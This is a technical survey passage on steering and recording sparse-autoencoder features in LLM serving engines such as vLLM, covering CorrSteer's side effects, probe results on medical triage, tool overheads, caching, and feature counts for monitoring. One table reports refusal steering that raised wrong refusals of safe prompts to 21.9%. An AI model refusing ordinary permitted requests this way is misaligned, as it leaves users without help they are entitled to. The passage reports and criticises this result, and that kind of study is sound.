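On MMLU, CorrSteer-A had a side-effect ratio of 0.21 and fine-tuning had one of 0.41. The project page, *CorrSteer* (2025), reports 879 changed answers for CorrSteer-A and 2,724 for fine-tuning. So steering turned about 185 correct answers wrong and fine-tuning about 1,100, for nearly the same final score. This is an advantage for an operator who wants to preserve existing behaviour. But the ratio covers only the task for which the method selected its features. O'Brien and colleagues measured harm on other tasks, where a method with a low side-effect ratio could still do badly.

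The project page also reports a sweep of steering strength that includes safe prompts and MMLU.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5× | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1× (default) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5× | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2× | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

As in Phi-3 Mini, wrong refusals rose more than correct ones. The paper says over-refusal remains low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 21.9%. At twice the default strength, the model became incoherent and almost stopped refusing, so the stronger steering made it less safe. MMLU scores hardly changed until that point, but MMLU is an easy test for this method because the answer is a single letter and steering affects only one position.

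### Features that predict an error without controlling it

CorrSteer's gains show that correlated features can be useful for steering. But in the medical triage study by Basu and colleagues, clamping 20 such features changed no answers. They chose these from 3,695 features that differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases. They set each of the 20 to its average activation on hazards the model had detected, and then to twice that value.

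Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The edit may also have been too small, since it used ordinary feature values and this SAE has so many features active at once. Clamping random features also changed nothing, which is consistent with the edit having little effect on the output. Their steering direction, derived from detected and missed hazards, corrected five cases and made five others wrong at a strength of 1, and it gave a clear net gain only at higher strengths.

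The study mainly contrasts a probe's score of 98.2% with a model's 45% detection rate for hazards. The probe's score is an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, so the difference between the two numbers means little. A better parser of the model's answers also raised the detection rate to 73%, because the original keyword list had missed advice such as contacting the patient's provider.

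Much of the probe's success could also come from vocabulary and style rather than the model's knowledge of the hazards. A physician wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real messages and almost all harmless. A rule that only recognised which half a case came from would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases. The probe already scored 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. Changing features that track a message's style is unlikely to improve a medical decision.

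Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a feature can predict an output without controlling it, even with clean data. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. More generally, steering can move activations in directions that don't vary on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that statistics from those prompts then can't determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model.

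After seeing the overall results, they picked an example from Gemma-2-9B. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature ranked first by its activations barely changes this probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although the edit is only a quarter as large.

The remedy is to use the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, which shows how a small change in each direction would affect the output:

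predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

For additive steering, the edit is α d_i, where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, and an operator can then take its dot product with every decoder direction to compare all the features in that layer.

Across four models, this prediction had the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe often predicted zero for features that never fire at the final token, the only position it reads, so its low score doesn't mean it was worse than guessing. In every task and model, features selected by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation.

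These tests measured the probability of short, known answers. For refusal, an operator would first have to choose an output to differentiate, such as the probability that a reply opens with a refusal. The gradient also describes only small changes. Its estimates were still good when Guo and colleagues steered by about a feature's maximum activation, but at five times the maximum they were off by more than half for most features. Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. At such strengths, an operator can learn the effect only by running and testing the steered model.

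## EasySteer, vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook: steering single requests in a shared batch

O'Brien and colleagues avoided most of the damage to other answers by steering Phi-3 Mini only on prompts that a classifier had flagged. On a live server, flagged and unflagged prompts go through the model in the same forward pass. The engine has to change only the rows of a large matrix that belong to flagged prompts, and those rows differ at every step.

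vLLM-Lens, IBM's vLLM Hook and Zhejiang University's EasySteer are three open-source tools that can steer single requests in a shared vLLM batch. Adding a vector takes almost no arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from losing vLLM's speed optimisations, above all CUDA graphs and prefix caching.

### Finding the right rows

At each step, vLLM puts the tokens of all active requests into one matrix, with one row per token. Suppose requests A, B, C and D share a step, and only B and D use steering.

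| Request | Phase | Tokens in this step | Rows | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prefill | 5 | 0–4 | None |
| B | Decode | 1 | 5 | French feature |
| C | Decode | 1 | 6 | None |
| D | Prefill | 3 | 7–9 | Food feature |

The engine keeps a list of boundaries, here 0, 5, 6, 7 and 10. One step later, A and D have finished prefill and every request has one token, so the boundaries are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. D has moved from rows 7–9 to row 3.

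*vLLM-lens*, a plug-in by Alan Cooney, uses this list. A request carries its steering instructions as extra arguments, alongside ordinary settings such as temperature. These arguments contain the vector, the layers, the scale and, optionally, the token positions to steer. Another option matches the vector's norm to that of the activations, which would help with the large differences in norm between models and layers.

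The plug-in intercepts the request and sends the vector to vLLM's workers, processes that typically control one GPU each. It also installs hooks, which are Python functions that PyTorch calls after a layer runs. During the forward pass, each hook looks up the boundaries and the list of request IDs. For D, it finds rows 7 to 9, adds the scaled vector to them and leaves the other seven rows unchanged.

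Engines often split a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate steps, as *Barter* (2026) describes, and they skip tokens whose keys and values are already cached. Row 7 could therefore hold the 2,000th token of D's prompt, so a tool that steers particular positions has to convert between positions in the prompt and rows in the current step.

With tensor parallelism, an operation called all-reduce adds up the GPUs' partial results and gives every GPU the total, so all of them hold identical copies of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens therefore records activations on only one GPU, but it steers on all of them. If only one of two GPUs added the vector, half of the next layer's attention heads would use the steered stream and the other half the original. It also matters where the vector is added, because if four GPUs each added it before the all-reduce, the total would contain it four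 times.

### Steering inside a CUDA graph

Python code does not run while the GPU replays a CUDA graph, so ordinary PyTorch hooks work only in eager mode, where the CPU launches each operation separately. Gordic explains that vLLM records graphs at startup for a range of batch sizes unless the operator passes "--enforce-eager". In an illustration on the SGLang blog, one forward pass takes 12 launches in eager mode, 4 with a breakable graph and 1 with a full graph.

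Eager mode slows decode most, because decode consists of many short operations and the time spent launching them is a larger share of the total. Zhao and colleagues note that engines commonly run prefill eagerly anyway, since prompt lengths vary too much to record a graph for each.

*vLLM Hook v1*, released in November 2026, builds steering into the CUDA graphs by default. It still accepts ordinary hooks, but those run only in eager mode. The published code shows how the plug-in captures attention data. It reserves memory at fixed addresses when the engine starts, and wraps the function that prepares each step's inputs so that the function also records which data belong to which request. The graph can then run the same operations on the same addresses every time.

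Steering can work the same way if the graph always performs the addition and only the numbers change. For row r:

x′_r = x_r + m_r α v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and m_r is 1 if the request in row r is to be steered and 0 otherwise. In the example, m for the food feature is 1 in rows 7 to 9 and 0 elsewhere. Before the next step, the engine writes a 1 only in row 3. The code needs no Python "if", though the GPU also does the addition for rows where it has no effect.

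*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system for vLLM built on this principle. It keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and steering method, and the GPU code checks the bit before changing a row. Steering can also depend on the model's activations. In one example, the system compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored direction and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector from layer 15 onwards. This all happens within one forward pass, without the separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used for conditional steering.

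A recorded graph is difficult to change. Restarting vLLM to add or remove a steering method took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds with larger models such as Qwen3-32B. During a restart, the server can't respond to requests, and unfinished requests lose their caches. Blum and colleagues instead switch individual operations on or off inside the recorded graph, which takes microseconds.

vLLM Hook also depends on a rewritten part of the engine. According to vLLM's *Model Runner V2*, each active request now keeps a fixed row in a table for its whole lifetime, and the GPU itself builds the list of boundaries. That should make it easier to keep steering settings on the GPU next to the request they belong to. However, as of version 0.18.0 the new runner did not support logits processors, so an operator who wants to combine steering with a per-request logit bias has to check whether a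 later version does.

### What EasySteer's measurements include

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed timings of the three tools. An operator can look up an SAE feature on Neuronpedia by its description, and EasySteer adds the feature's decoder direction at the chosen layers. It can restrict steering to prefill, to decode or to particular tokens, so an operator could steer only the response, as Anthropic proposed after its own experiments.

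The timings come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answering mathematics questions on one A6000 GPU. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same and every run produced the same number of tokens. EasySteer added the vector at every token position. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long).

| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Batched, short | Batched, long |
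|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.6 | 58.6 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 53.3 | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 44.4 | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

With batched long answers, steering one layer reduced throughput by 4% and steering all layers reduced it by 6%. For a single long request, the reductions were 14% and 16%. Each step requires some bookkeeping time regardless of how many requests it contains, so a full batch spreads that time over more tokens.

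The single-request figures also indicate that the addition itself accounts for little of the slowdown. Steering one layer lengthened the time per token from 14.7 to 17.1 milliseconds, and steering the other 27 layers as well added only another half a millisecond. If the addition were slow, steering 28 layers would add about 28 times as much delay as steering one. In the short runs, the other 27 layers added more, about 2.3 milliseconds together, but that is still far less than 27 times the delay from the first.

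Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as two older steering libraries, pyreft and repeng. Most of the speedup comes from vLLM's batching. With a single long request, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

Blum and colleagues later got much worse results with EasySteer. They ran four steering methods in its eager mode on Llama 3.1 8B, using two A100 GPUs and enough requests to keep the server full. Throughput fell by 56% to 82%. In their own system, the same methods reduced throughput by at most 6%.

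The baselines probably explain the difference. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM running CUDA graphs. The sample code from Xu and colleagues turns graphs off, and their unsteered baseline seems to have run without them too. An A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes per second, and the model's weights take up roughly 3 gigabytes, so reading them should take about 4 milliseconds per token, but the baseline took 14.7. If the steered and unsteered runs both had graphs off, EasySteer's 4% to 6% is the overhead of steering relative to vLLM without graphs.

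EasySteer has since gained a mode that runs inside the graph. Blum and colleagues found that this mode's overhead was about as low as their own system's, but it handles only simple steering with a single vector. For anything more complex, EasySteer splits the graph and runs the steering code between the parts, which reduced throughput by up to 39%. Adding a stored SAE feature can be done in the in-graph mode. Clamping depends on the feature's current activation, so it would probably require splitting the graph.

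Zero-valued vectors also leave out steering's effect on answer length, which can matter more than the time per token. Zwirner and colleagues found that steered models sometimes kept writing after finishing a translation. Steering can also shorten answers. Xu and colleagues used vectors (not SAE features) to reduce second-guessing in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering at the breaks between reasoning steps. On GSM8K, the average answer fell from 2,435 to 1,460 tokens, a 40% reduction that easily outweighs a 16% slower engine, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, answers were only 13% shorter and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

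### The arithmetic for an 8B model

We can calculate how much overhead steering should have if the software added none of its own. A model with 8 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096 does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion operations (16 GFLOP). At 16 bits per number, its weights take up 16 gigabytes.

Adding a stored vector takes 4,096 additions. Clamping one feature of a threshold SAE takes a little more computation, because the engine first has to compute the feature's activation from its encoder direction. Each GPU has its own copy of the residual stream, so it can do this without fetching data from the others. A TopK SAE needs the full encoder, which has 4,096 × 32,768 weights for a dictionary of 32,768 features.

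| Operation on one token | Operations | Share of the model's compute | Weights to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a stored vector | 4,096 | 0.00003% | 8 KB |
| Clamp one threshold feature | about 16,000 | 0.0001% | 16 KB |
| Encode 32,768 features | 0.27 GFLOP | 1.7% | 268 MB |
| Encode about a million features | 8.6 GFLOP | 54% | 8.6 GB |

These calculations cover one layer and leave out the model's attention over earlier tokens. Including it would make the shares slightly smaller. The choice between a threshold and TopK matters so much for clamping because, with a million features, the TopK encoder takes about half as much computation as the model itself, while the threshold version still needs only two vectors.

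Measured slowdowns are larger for full SAEs. Blum and colleagues ran SAEs inside the CUDA graph on four models. An SAE on one layer increased the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. The slowdown depends on the size of the SAE, so these figures aren't a direct test of the 1.7% in the table. Memory explains part of the gap, though.

An SAE takes up GPU memory that the key-value cache could use. Llama 3.1 8B stores 128 kilobytes of keys and values per token, so an encoder of 268 megabytes displaces the cache for 2,048 tokens, and one with a million features displaces the cache for about 65,000. Blum and colleagues measured this effect on Llama 3.1 70B, with prompts and answers of 6,000 tokens each. Five SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Switching off the SAEs' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving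 their memory back to the cache raised it by another 20%, because the server could then process about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

Research code can be slower than the arithmetic or these measurements suggest. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, report 6.20 to 6.64 seconds per token with SAE steering on V100 GPUs, against 0.40 seconds for a fine-tuned model. They attribute the slowdown to their code encoding and decoding every token with the full SAE. But the largest SAE they list, with about 128,000 features for GPT-2, has roughly 0.8 gigabytes of weights at 32 bits per number, which a V100 can read in about a millisecond. Nearly all of the six seconds and most of the 0.40 seconds must therefore come from the software.

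For this method, the SAE doesn't have to run at all while the model is answering. Joshi and colleagues give each feature a fixed score s_i for how specific it is to the topic, then raise its activation by α s_i. Decoding the new activations gives:

x′ = W_dec (z + α s) = W_dec z + α W_dec s

The last term is the same for every token, so an operator could compute it once and add it to the original activation as a steering vector. This would take 4,096 additions per token in the example model. The output would differ because Joshi and colleagues pass on only the SAE's reconstruction, while adding the vector to the original activation also keeps the reconstruction error, and keeping it is normally an advantage.

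### Cached prefixes

If a steered request reuses keys and values from an unsteered one, or the other way round, no error message appears, and the model answers from a mixture of text processed with and without steering.

Keeping steered and unsteered caches separate can take far more compute than the steering itself. In the workload that *Vesta* (2026) analyses, 80.6% of requests reused at least 90% of their prompt. If a 10,000-token prompt has 9,000 tokens in the cache and steering makes that cache unusable, the engine has to process 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000. For the 8B model, the extra work is about 144,000 GFLOP, while adding a vector to all 10,000 tokens takes 0.04 GFLOP.

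How often this happens depends on how many different settings the operator allows. Requests with the same vector, strength and layers can share a cache. If the operator offers one steered version of the model, the server needs two copies of each popular prefix, and most requests can reuse one of them. If every user can set a slider, a long system prompt needs a new copy for almost every slider position. The copies also take up memory. According to *Vesta*, the cache for a single 64,000-token request on the Hy3 model needs 10 gigabytes.

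Within one conversation, the cache stays valid as long as the user keeps the same steering setting. If the user changes the strength partway through, the cached entries for all earlier turns are out of date. The engine can then recompute them or keep them, but if it keeps them, the old steering still has some influence.

Steering only the response avoids much of the loss, since the prompt's keys and values stay the same as without steering. But the response becomes part of the next prompt. If the user then turns steering off, the cached keys and values for the response are still steered, and a cache that compares only text can reuse them. The operator needs a separate cache salt for those blocks too.

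In principle, some of the cache remains usable even when the prompt is steered. Steering after layer 16 of 32 doesn't change the keys and values of the first 16 layers. But a vLLM cache block covers all layers, so the engine can't reuse half of it. Blum and colleagues list as a limitation of their system that requests sharing a cached prefix cannot use different steering methods. Operators of any of these tools should test for this limitation before letting users choose their own settings.

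### Speculative decoding

Engines often use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses in one forward pass. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the engine accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it samples a replacement from the tokens whose probability the draft model underestimated, in proportion to p − q. The final text therefore follows the main model's probabilities exactly.

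Steering the main model changes p, so the output is still correct for the steered model. But the draft model isn't steered, so its predictions get worse. The average acceptance rate is the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens. In the three-token example from the section on Steerling-8B, the probabilities were 9%, 67% and 24% before steering and 38%, 53% and 9% after it. A draft model that matched the unsteered model perfectly would drop from 100% acceptance to 9 + 53 + 9 = 71%. If it predicts three tokens at a time and this rate holds, each pass of the main model gives about 2.6 tokens on average instead of 4.

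That would be a larger slowdown than any overhead measured inside the graph, but the calculation uses invented probabilities. Real steering may hardly change the probability of most tokens, and real draft models are never perfect. An operator can easily measure the effect by comparing acceptance rates with steering on and off.

The draft model usually can't use the same steering vector, because a feature's direction is specific to one layer of one model, and the draft model may have a different hidden size. A logit bias is simpler, since the operator can apply it to both models if they share a vocabulary. Some draft methods, such as EAGLE, start from the main model's activations, which already include the steering, so their guesses may partly adapt to it.

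The check also gives a request in the decode phase several rows in each step, so a steering tool built for one row per decoding request would miss some of them. Tools that use the boundary list, as vLLM-Lens does, handle this without changes.

### Folding a constant vector into the weights

If every request on a server gets the same steering, the operator can make it part of the model. A layer's MLP ends with a matrix multiplication whose result goes into the residual stream. Adding a bias to that result has exactly the same effect as adding the steering vector after the layer:

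x + W h + α d = x + (W h + b), with b = α d

Here x is the residual stream before the MLP's output is added, and h is the vector inside the MLP. Models such as Llama have no bias at this point, so the operator must add one to the model's code. The engine then runs the steered model like any other, so CUDA graphs work as usual. The prefix cache contains only steered values because every request is steered.

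This suits a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude, where everyone talks to the same steered model, but a service where users choose their own settings would need a separate server for each one. A second copy of the 8B model takes 16 gigabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a second steering vector. The operator also has to empty the cache after changing the steering strength.

Clamping can't be done with a bias alone, because the change is c d − z d, where c d is constant but z depends on the token. However, z is the output of a single artificial neuron whose input weights are the feature's encoder direction, and −d can serve as the neuron's output weights. The operator could therefore add a one-neuron layer to the model. The layer would need its own code, since the model's existing MLPs use a different activation function and normalise their input. A CUDA graph could record the layer, because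 the layer requires no decisions in Python.

### The cost of a steering prompt

*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), by the first author of AxBench, argues that the space a steering prompt takes up in every request is too small to matter, though saving that space is a common argument for steering over prompting. A steering prompt of 100 tokens takes up about 2.5% of the key-value cache in a context of 4,096 tokens, and the share shrinks as the context grows.

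Wu also estimates that the extra compute is well below 1% for long contexts, but counts only one attention head of width 64 per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, each of width 128. If we count all of them, a new token's attention to 100 prompt tokens takes about 0.05 GFLOP, or 0.3% of the model's compute, and its attention to 400 takes about 1.3%. That is still a small share, though it is over 10,000 times as much arithmetic as adding a vector.

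The engine also has to process the steering prompt once. For a 100-token prompt, this takes 1,600 GFLOP, as much arithmetic as generating 100 tokens, though prefill does it much faster. If many requests start with the same steering prompt, caching avoids nearly all of this computation.

A prompt can break cache sharing too. Two users who ask about the same long document can't share its cached keys and values if different steering prompts come before it. The operator can avoid this by putting the instruction after the document. Steering only the positions after the document would also let them share the cache, if the tool supports that.

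In other respects, prompting is simpler to serve. CUDA graphs need no changes, and in speculative decoding the draft model also gets the instruction. Blum and colleagues measured overheads of 0.5% to 5.6% for simple steering and probing in their system on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about what a prompt of a few hundred tokens should add. The figure for the prompt is calculated, because they didn't time one on the same server. In eager mode, steering clearly adds more overhead than prompting.

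An operator therefore needs a reason other than cost to steer. Wu suggests robustness, because a user's message can override or weaken an instruction in the prompt but can't remove a vector that the server adds. *On representation steering* supports this with a method that trains interventions to suppress a concept. On larger Gemma 3 models, the method did better than ordinary training and withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated a suppression prompt. Those interventions were not SAE features, which have so far done much worse than trained vectors on AxBench.

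## Kimi K2 Thinking and DMI-Lib: recording activations from a running engine

To steer a model, an operator sends a vector to the GPU once and reuses it for every token. Recording is harder because every token produces new activations, which have to travel over the PCIe link to the computer's main memory while the GPU generates text. On an H100, this link carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the GPU's own memory.

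Waiting can slow the model even when the link has spare bandwidth. The CPU normally launches operations ahead of time, so the GPU always has work queued. A simple copy to main memory makes the CPU wait until the copy finishes, and the GPU then has to wait for new work. The recorder can't postpone the copy, because the engine soon overwrites the activations with other results. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Returning activations through the library's built-in option made a prefill step take 106% longer, although the model's own computation ran at nearly full speed.

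### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, describes how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, to train an SAE. Goodfire modified SGLang to capture the residual stream at one layer. The model runs across eight GPUs, and the capture happens just after they have combined their partial results, so nobody has to piece the vector together afterwards. The data then reaches the disk in four steps:

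1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a reserved area of its own memory. This copy is fast because it doesn't cross the PCIe link, and the engine can carry on.
2. The engine adds a small record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that wraps around to its start. The record holds the location of the staged copy, details of the tokens in it, and a GPU signal that marks the copy as complete.
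3. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal and moves the activations into pinned memory, a part of main memory that the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
4. A writer thread sorts the activations by sequence, compresses them and saves them.

The writer needs the sorting step because a batch mixes tokens from unrelated documents. Suppose a batch has 300 rows from one document followed by 200 from another, and the engine already processed 2,048 tokens of the first document in an earlier step. The writer has to cut the batch after row 300 and number the first document's rows from 2,048. Some of SGLang's internal fields also change meaning between prefill and decode. A mistake here could easily go unnoticed, because an SAE trains on the vectors alone and would learn the same features. But their descriptions would come from the wrong text.

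Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2 has a hidden size of 7,168, so an uncompressed activation vector takes 14,336 bytes at 16 bits per number, and compression saved about a quarter of that. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. At that speed, recording all 3 billion tokens takes 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten.

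The activations total about 200 megabytes per second per machine, less than 1% of what a modern PCIe link can carry. The pipeline therefore mainly prevents waiting and absorbs differences in speed between the GPU and the disk. Recording all 61 layers would produce about 12 gigabytes per second, which would be much harder to handle. Goodfire says a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. It doesn't give the engine's speed without recording, so the overhead is unknown.

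The pipeline records prefill only. Goodfire generated the model's responses beforehand, then ran the finished text through the model as a prompt. Goodfire also left out CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. A chat service has to decode, but an operator who doesn't need immediate results could rerun finished conversations on a separate server in the same way. Since later tokens never change the activations of earlier ones, the rerun gives the same activations apart from rounding, as long as it repeats any steering. Rerunning 1% of conversations takes roughly 1% more compute and doesn't delay live users, but it happens too late to stop a bad answer.

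Goodfire built live steering on top of the recording code, using features from the new SAE to strengthen or weaken concepts while Kimi K2 generated its chain of thought. It published examples but not the implementation or any measurements of speed or answer quality.

### DMI-Lib's two ring buffers

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, also records activations during decode, so it has to work inside CUDA graphs. A researcher inserts capture points, called HookPoints, into the model's code. Each HookPoint launches a GPU operation that copies the activation into a buffer. A CUDA graph can include this operation, unlike the Python call that an ordinary PyTorch hook makes.

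The activations go into a "payload ring" in GPU memory. A second ring, the "meta ring", lists where each activation starts, how long it is and whether it is ready. It sits in memory that the CPU can check with little overhead. A CPU thread monitors the meta ring and moves finished activations across the link in batches. The requests in the batch and the capture points that will run are known before each step, so the CPU lists them in advance and matches the list to the activations in order of arrival. The GPU therefore doesn't handle request IDs.

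On Qwen3-1.7B, this added 5% to the time of a decode step. Using Python-style capture instead of the rings added 64%, mostly because the model could no longer run as a CUDA graph. Capturing the residual stream left the model's output exactly the same. Capturing attention queries or keys at 16 bits could change the output slightly, because the extra copy stops the compiler from merging operations, which changes the rounding.

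In the main offline test, Yu and colleagues ran 500 requests from each of two collections of chatbot conversations through Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on one H100. The table shows how much slower each setup was than the Transformers library without recording. NNsight is a research library for inspecting models. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Method | One capture point per layer | Seven per layer |
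|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% | 0.4–6.8% |
| Transformers with a rewritten generation loop | 20.0–42.5% | – |
| PyTorch hooks | – | 34.0–59.8% |
| NNsight | 21.4–57.2% | 54.1–71.2% |

In the online test, the same three models ran in vLLM while requests arrived at random. Under moderate load, recording every layer's residual stream increased the time per token by about 6% on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per token with the debugging interface of NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM at one request per second, compared with 4.5 in vLLM without recording.

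IBM's vLLM Hook did worst, taking 10 to 15 times as long as plain vLLM to produce the first token. But the test used version 0, which made the model wait for every copy. *vLLM Hook v1* captures activations inside CUDA graphs by default, so the result is out of date.

The overhead figures for DMI-Lib also exclude the time spent writing to disk, because Yu and colleagues kept their database in main memory. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, saving to a database on disk made the run 4.9% longer than recording without a database. An operator who wants a permanent archive should expect both the recording overhead and the extra time for saving to disk.

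### When the link is full

A ring buffer can absorb a short burst of data, but it fills up if the GPU keeps producing data faster than the link can carry it. If the excess is one gigabyte per second, a two-gigabyte ring fills in two seconds, and the engine then has to stall or lose data.

By default, DMI-Lib stalls the model when the ring is full. Its "best-effort" policy drops data instead. Before each step, the CPU writes a list of the requests whose data should be kept, and the GPU's copy operation reads that list, so the CUDA graph stays the same. The "drop-recent" rule drops data from the newest requests first, so that the records are complete for older requests, which will probably finish sooner. The "keep-by-pattern" rule gives priority to requests whose text or ID matches a condition.

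Yu and colleagues tested an extreme case, capturing 325 points during prefill, including full attention patterns, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Recording everything added 575% to 726% to the running time, and larger rings only delayed the slowdown. Dropping some requests cut the overhead in one setup from 692% to 56%, which is still too high for a public service. Capturing fewer kinds of activation worked better, adding between 0.4% and 17%.

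Drop-recent could mislead someone who monitors features, because it tends to discard prompts and keep answers. This happens because a request is newest while the engine is processing its prompt. A feature that fires mainly on users' questions would seem to become rarer whenever the server got busy. A safer choice is keep-by-pattern with a condition on a random request ID, such as the last two digits being 00. This gives priority to about 1% of requests regardless of their length or arrival time, and the analyst can ignore anything else DMI-Lib saves.

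### vLLM's built-in extraction

Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has had a built-in way to save activations, mainly to train draft models for speculative decoding. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the engine could already pass activations from the main model to draft models such as EAGLE. The new feature adds a dummy draft model that stores those activations in its own part of the key-value cache. A connector then writes them to disk.

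This design stores activations in the same paged memory system as the keys and values, so they should still be available when a request reuses a cached prefix. A recorder attached to the forward pass would miss the activations for that prefix.

But saving activations from four layers of a model with a hidden size of 4,096 takes 32 kilobytes per token, or 268 megabytes for a request of 8,192 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this would increase the cache's memory use by a quarter for the same text.

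The first version saved hidden states only for prompt tokens and made the engine wait for the disk. According to vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, it can now also save them for generated tokens and write to disk in background threads. However, the operator must turn off chunked prefill, so a long prompt can delay other users' requests. The feature also uses the speculative decoding setting, so the same server probably can't also run a real draft model.

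ProjectDMX, the group behind DMI-Lib, compared it with vLLM's hidden state extraction on Qwen3-4B prefill, using one A100 GPU. *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports slowdowns of 2.7% for DMI-Lib and 41.7% for vLLM's tool at a batch size of 32, although DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data. For a single request, the slowdowns were much closer, at 14.0% and 20.4%.

DMI-Lib could not have kept up the reported 23,995 tokens per second for long. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM saved 37 vectors per token. Each has 2,560 numbers, which makes 189 kilobytes per token. DMI-Lib captured 13 times as much, about 2.5 megabytes per token. At the reported speed, it would have produced 59 gigabytes per second, nearly twice the maximum of an A100's PCIe link. Either the test ended before the buffers filled, or some of the data crossed the link outside the timed period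 or never crossed it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the overhead of capturing activations than of exporting them continuously.

### Counting features on the GPU

Running the SAE on the GPU reduces the data to the active features, and for continuous monitoring the GPU can reduce it much further by exporting only counts. For example, a model might have 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, with an SAE that has 65,536 features, 64 of them active per token. A raw activation takes 8,192 bytes, while the indices and values of the active features take 384 bytes. To export counts, the GPU keeps a four-byte counter for each feature and exports all the counters once a minute. The last column of the table assumes a server that processes 10,000 tokens per second.

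| What leaves the GPU | Size | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, all 32 layers | 262,144 bytes per token | 226 TB |
| Raw activations, one layer | 8,192 bytes per token | 7.1 TB |
| Active features, one layer | 384 bytes per token | 332 GB |
| Feature counts, one layer | 262,144 bytes per minute | 0.4 GB |

Even the first row requires only 2.6 gigabytes per second, which the link can carry, so the main reason to prefer counts is that they take less storage. Their size also stays the same when traffic grows. However, the server has to run the full encoder to produce them, which increased the time per token by a few percent in tests by Blum and colleagues. Their system copies small outputs such as feature indices to the CPU at the end of each step, when the engine synchronises with the CPU anyway.

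Where the features are computed can matter far more than how many bytes they take. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) read 15 chosen features from a threshold SAE on Gemma 3 4B. vLLM kept at least 96% of its normal throughput when the GPU computed the features inside the compiled model, but 17% when the CPU side evaluated them, because every feature value forced the CPU and GPU to wait for each other.

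The counting code also has to skip padding rows in CUDA graphs and rejected draft tokens in speculative decoding, because otherwise the totals include tokens that no user wrote or saw.

If a feature's count triples, the cause could be a new subject in many conversations or a single user who pasted in a long document. The server can separate these cases by keeping one bit per feature for each active request and adding the bits to a second set of counters when the request ends. With 65,536 features, the bits take 8 kilobytes per request, as much as one raw activation.

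The totals also don't show which features fired together. A feature for medicines and one for dosages could each fire in 1% of conversations, and the counts would be the same whether they fired in the same conversations or different ones. Nor do the totals show how strongly a feature fired, unless the server also adds up the activations.

It makes sense to count features on all traffic and record more detail for a sample of requests. The sample gives the operator examples for finding out what caused a change, but it would miss most occurrences of rare features. On this server, a feature that fires on one token in a million fires about 860 times a day, and a 1% sample would contain only about nine of those.

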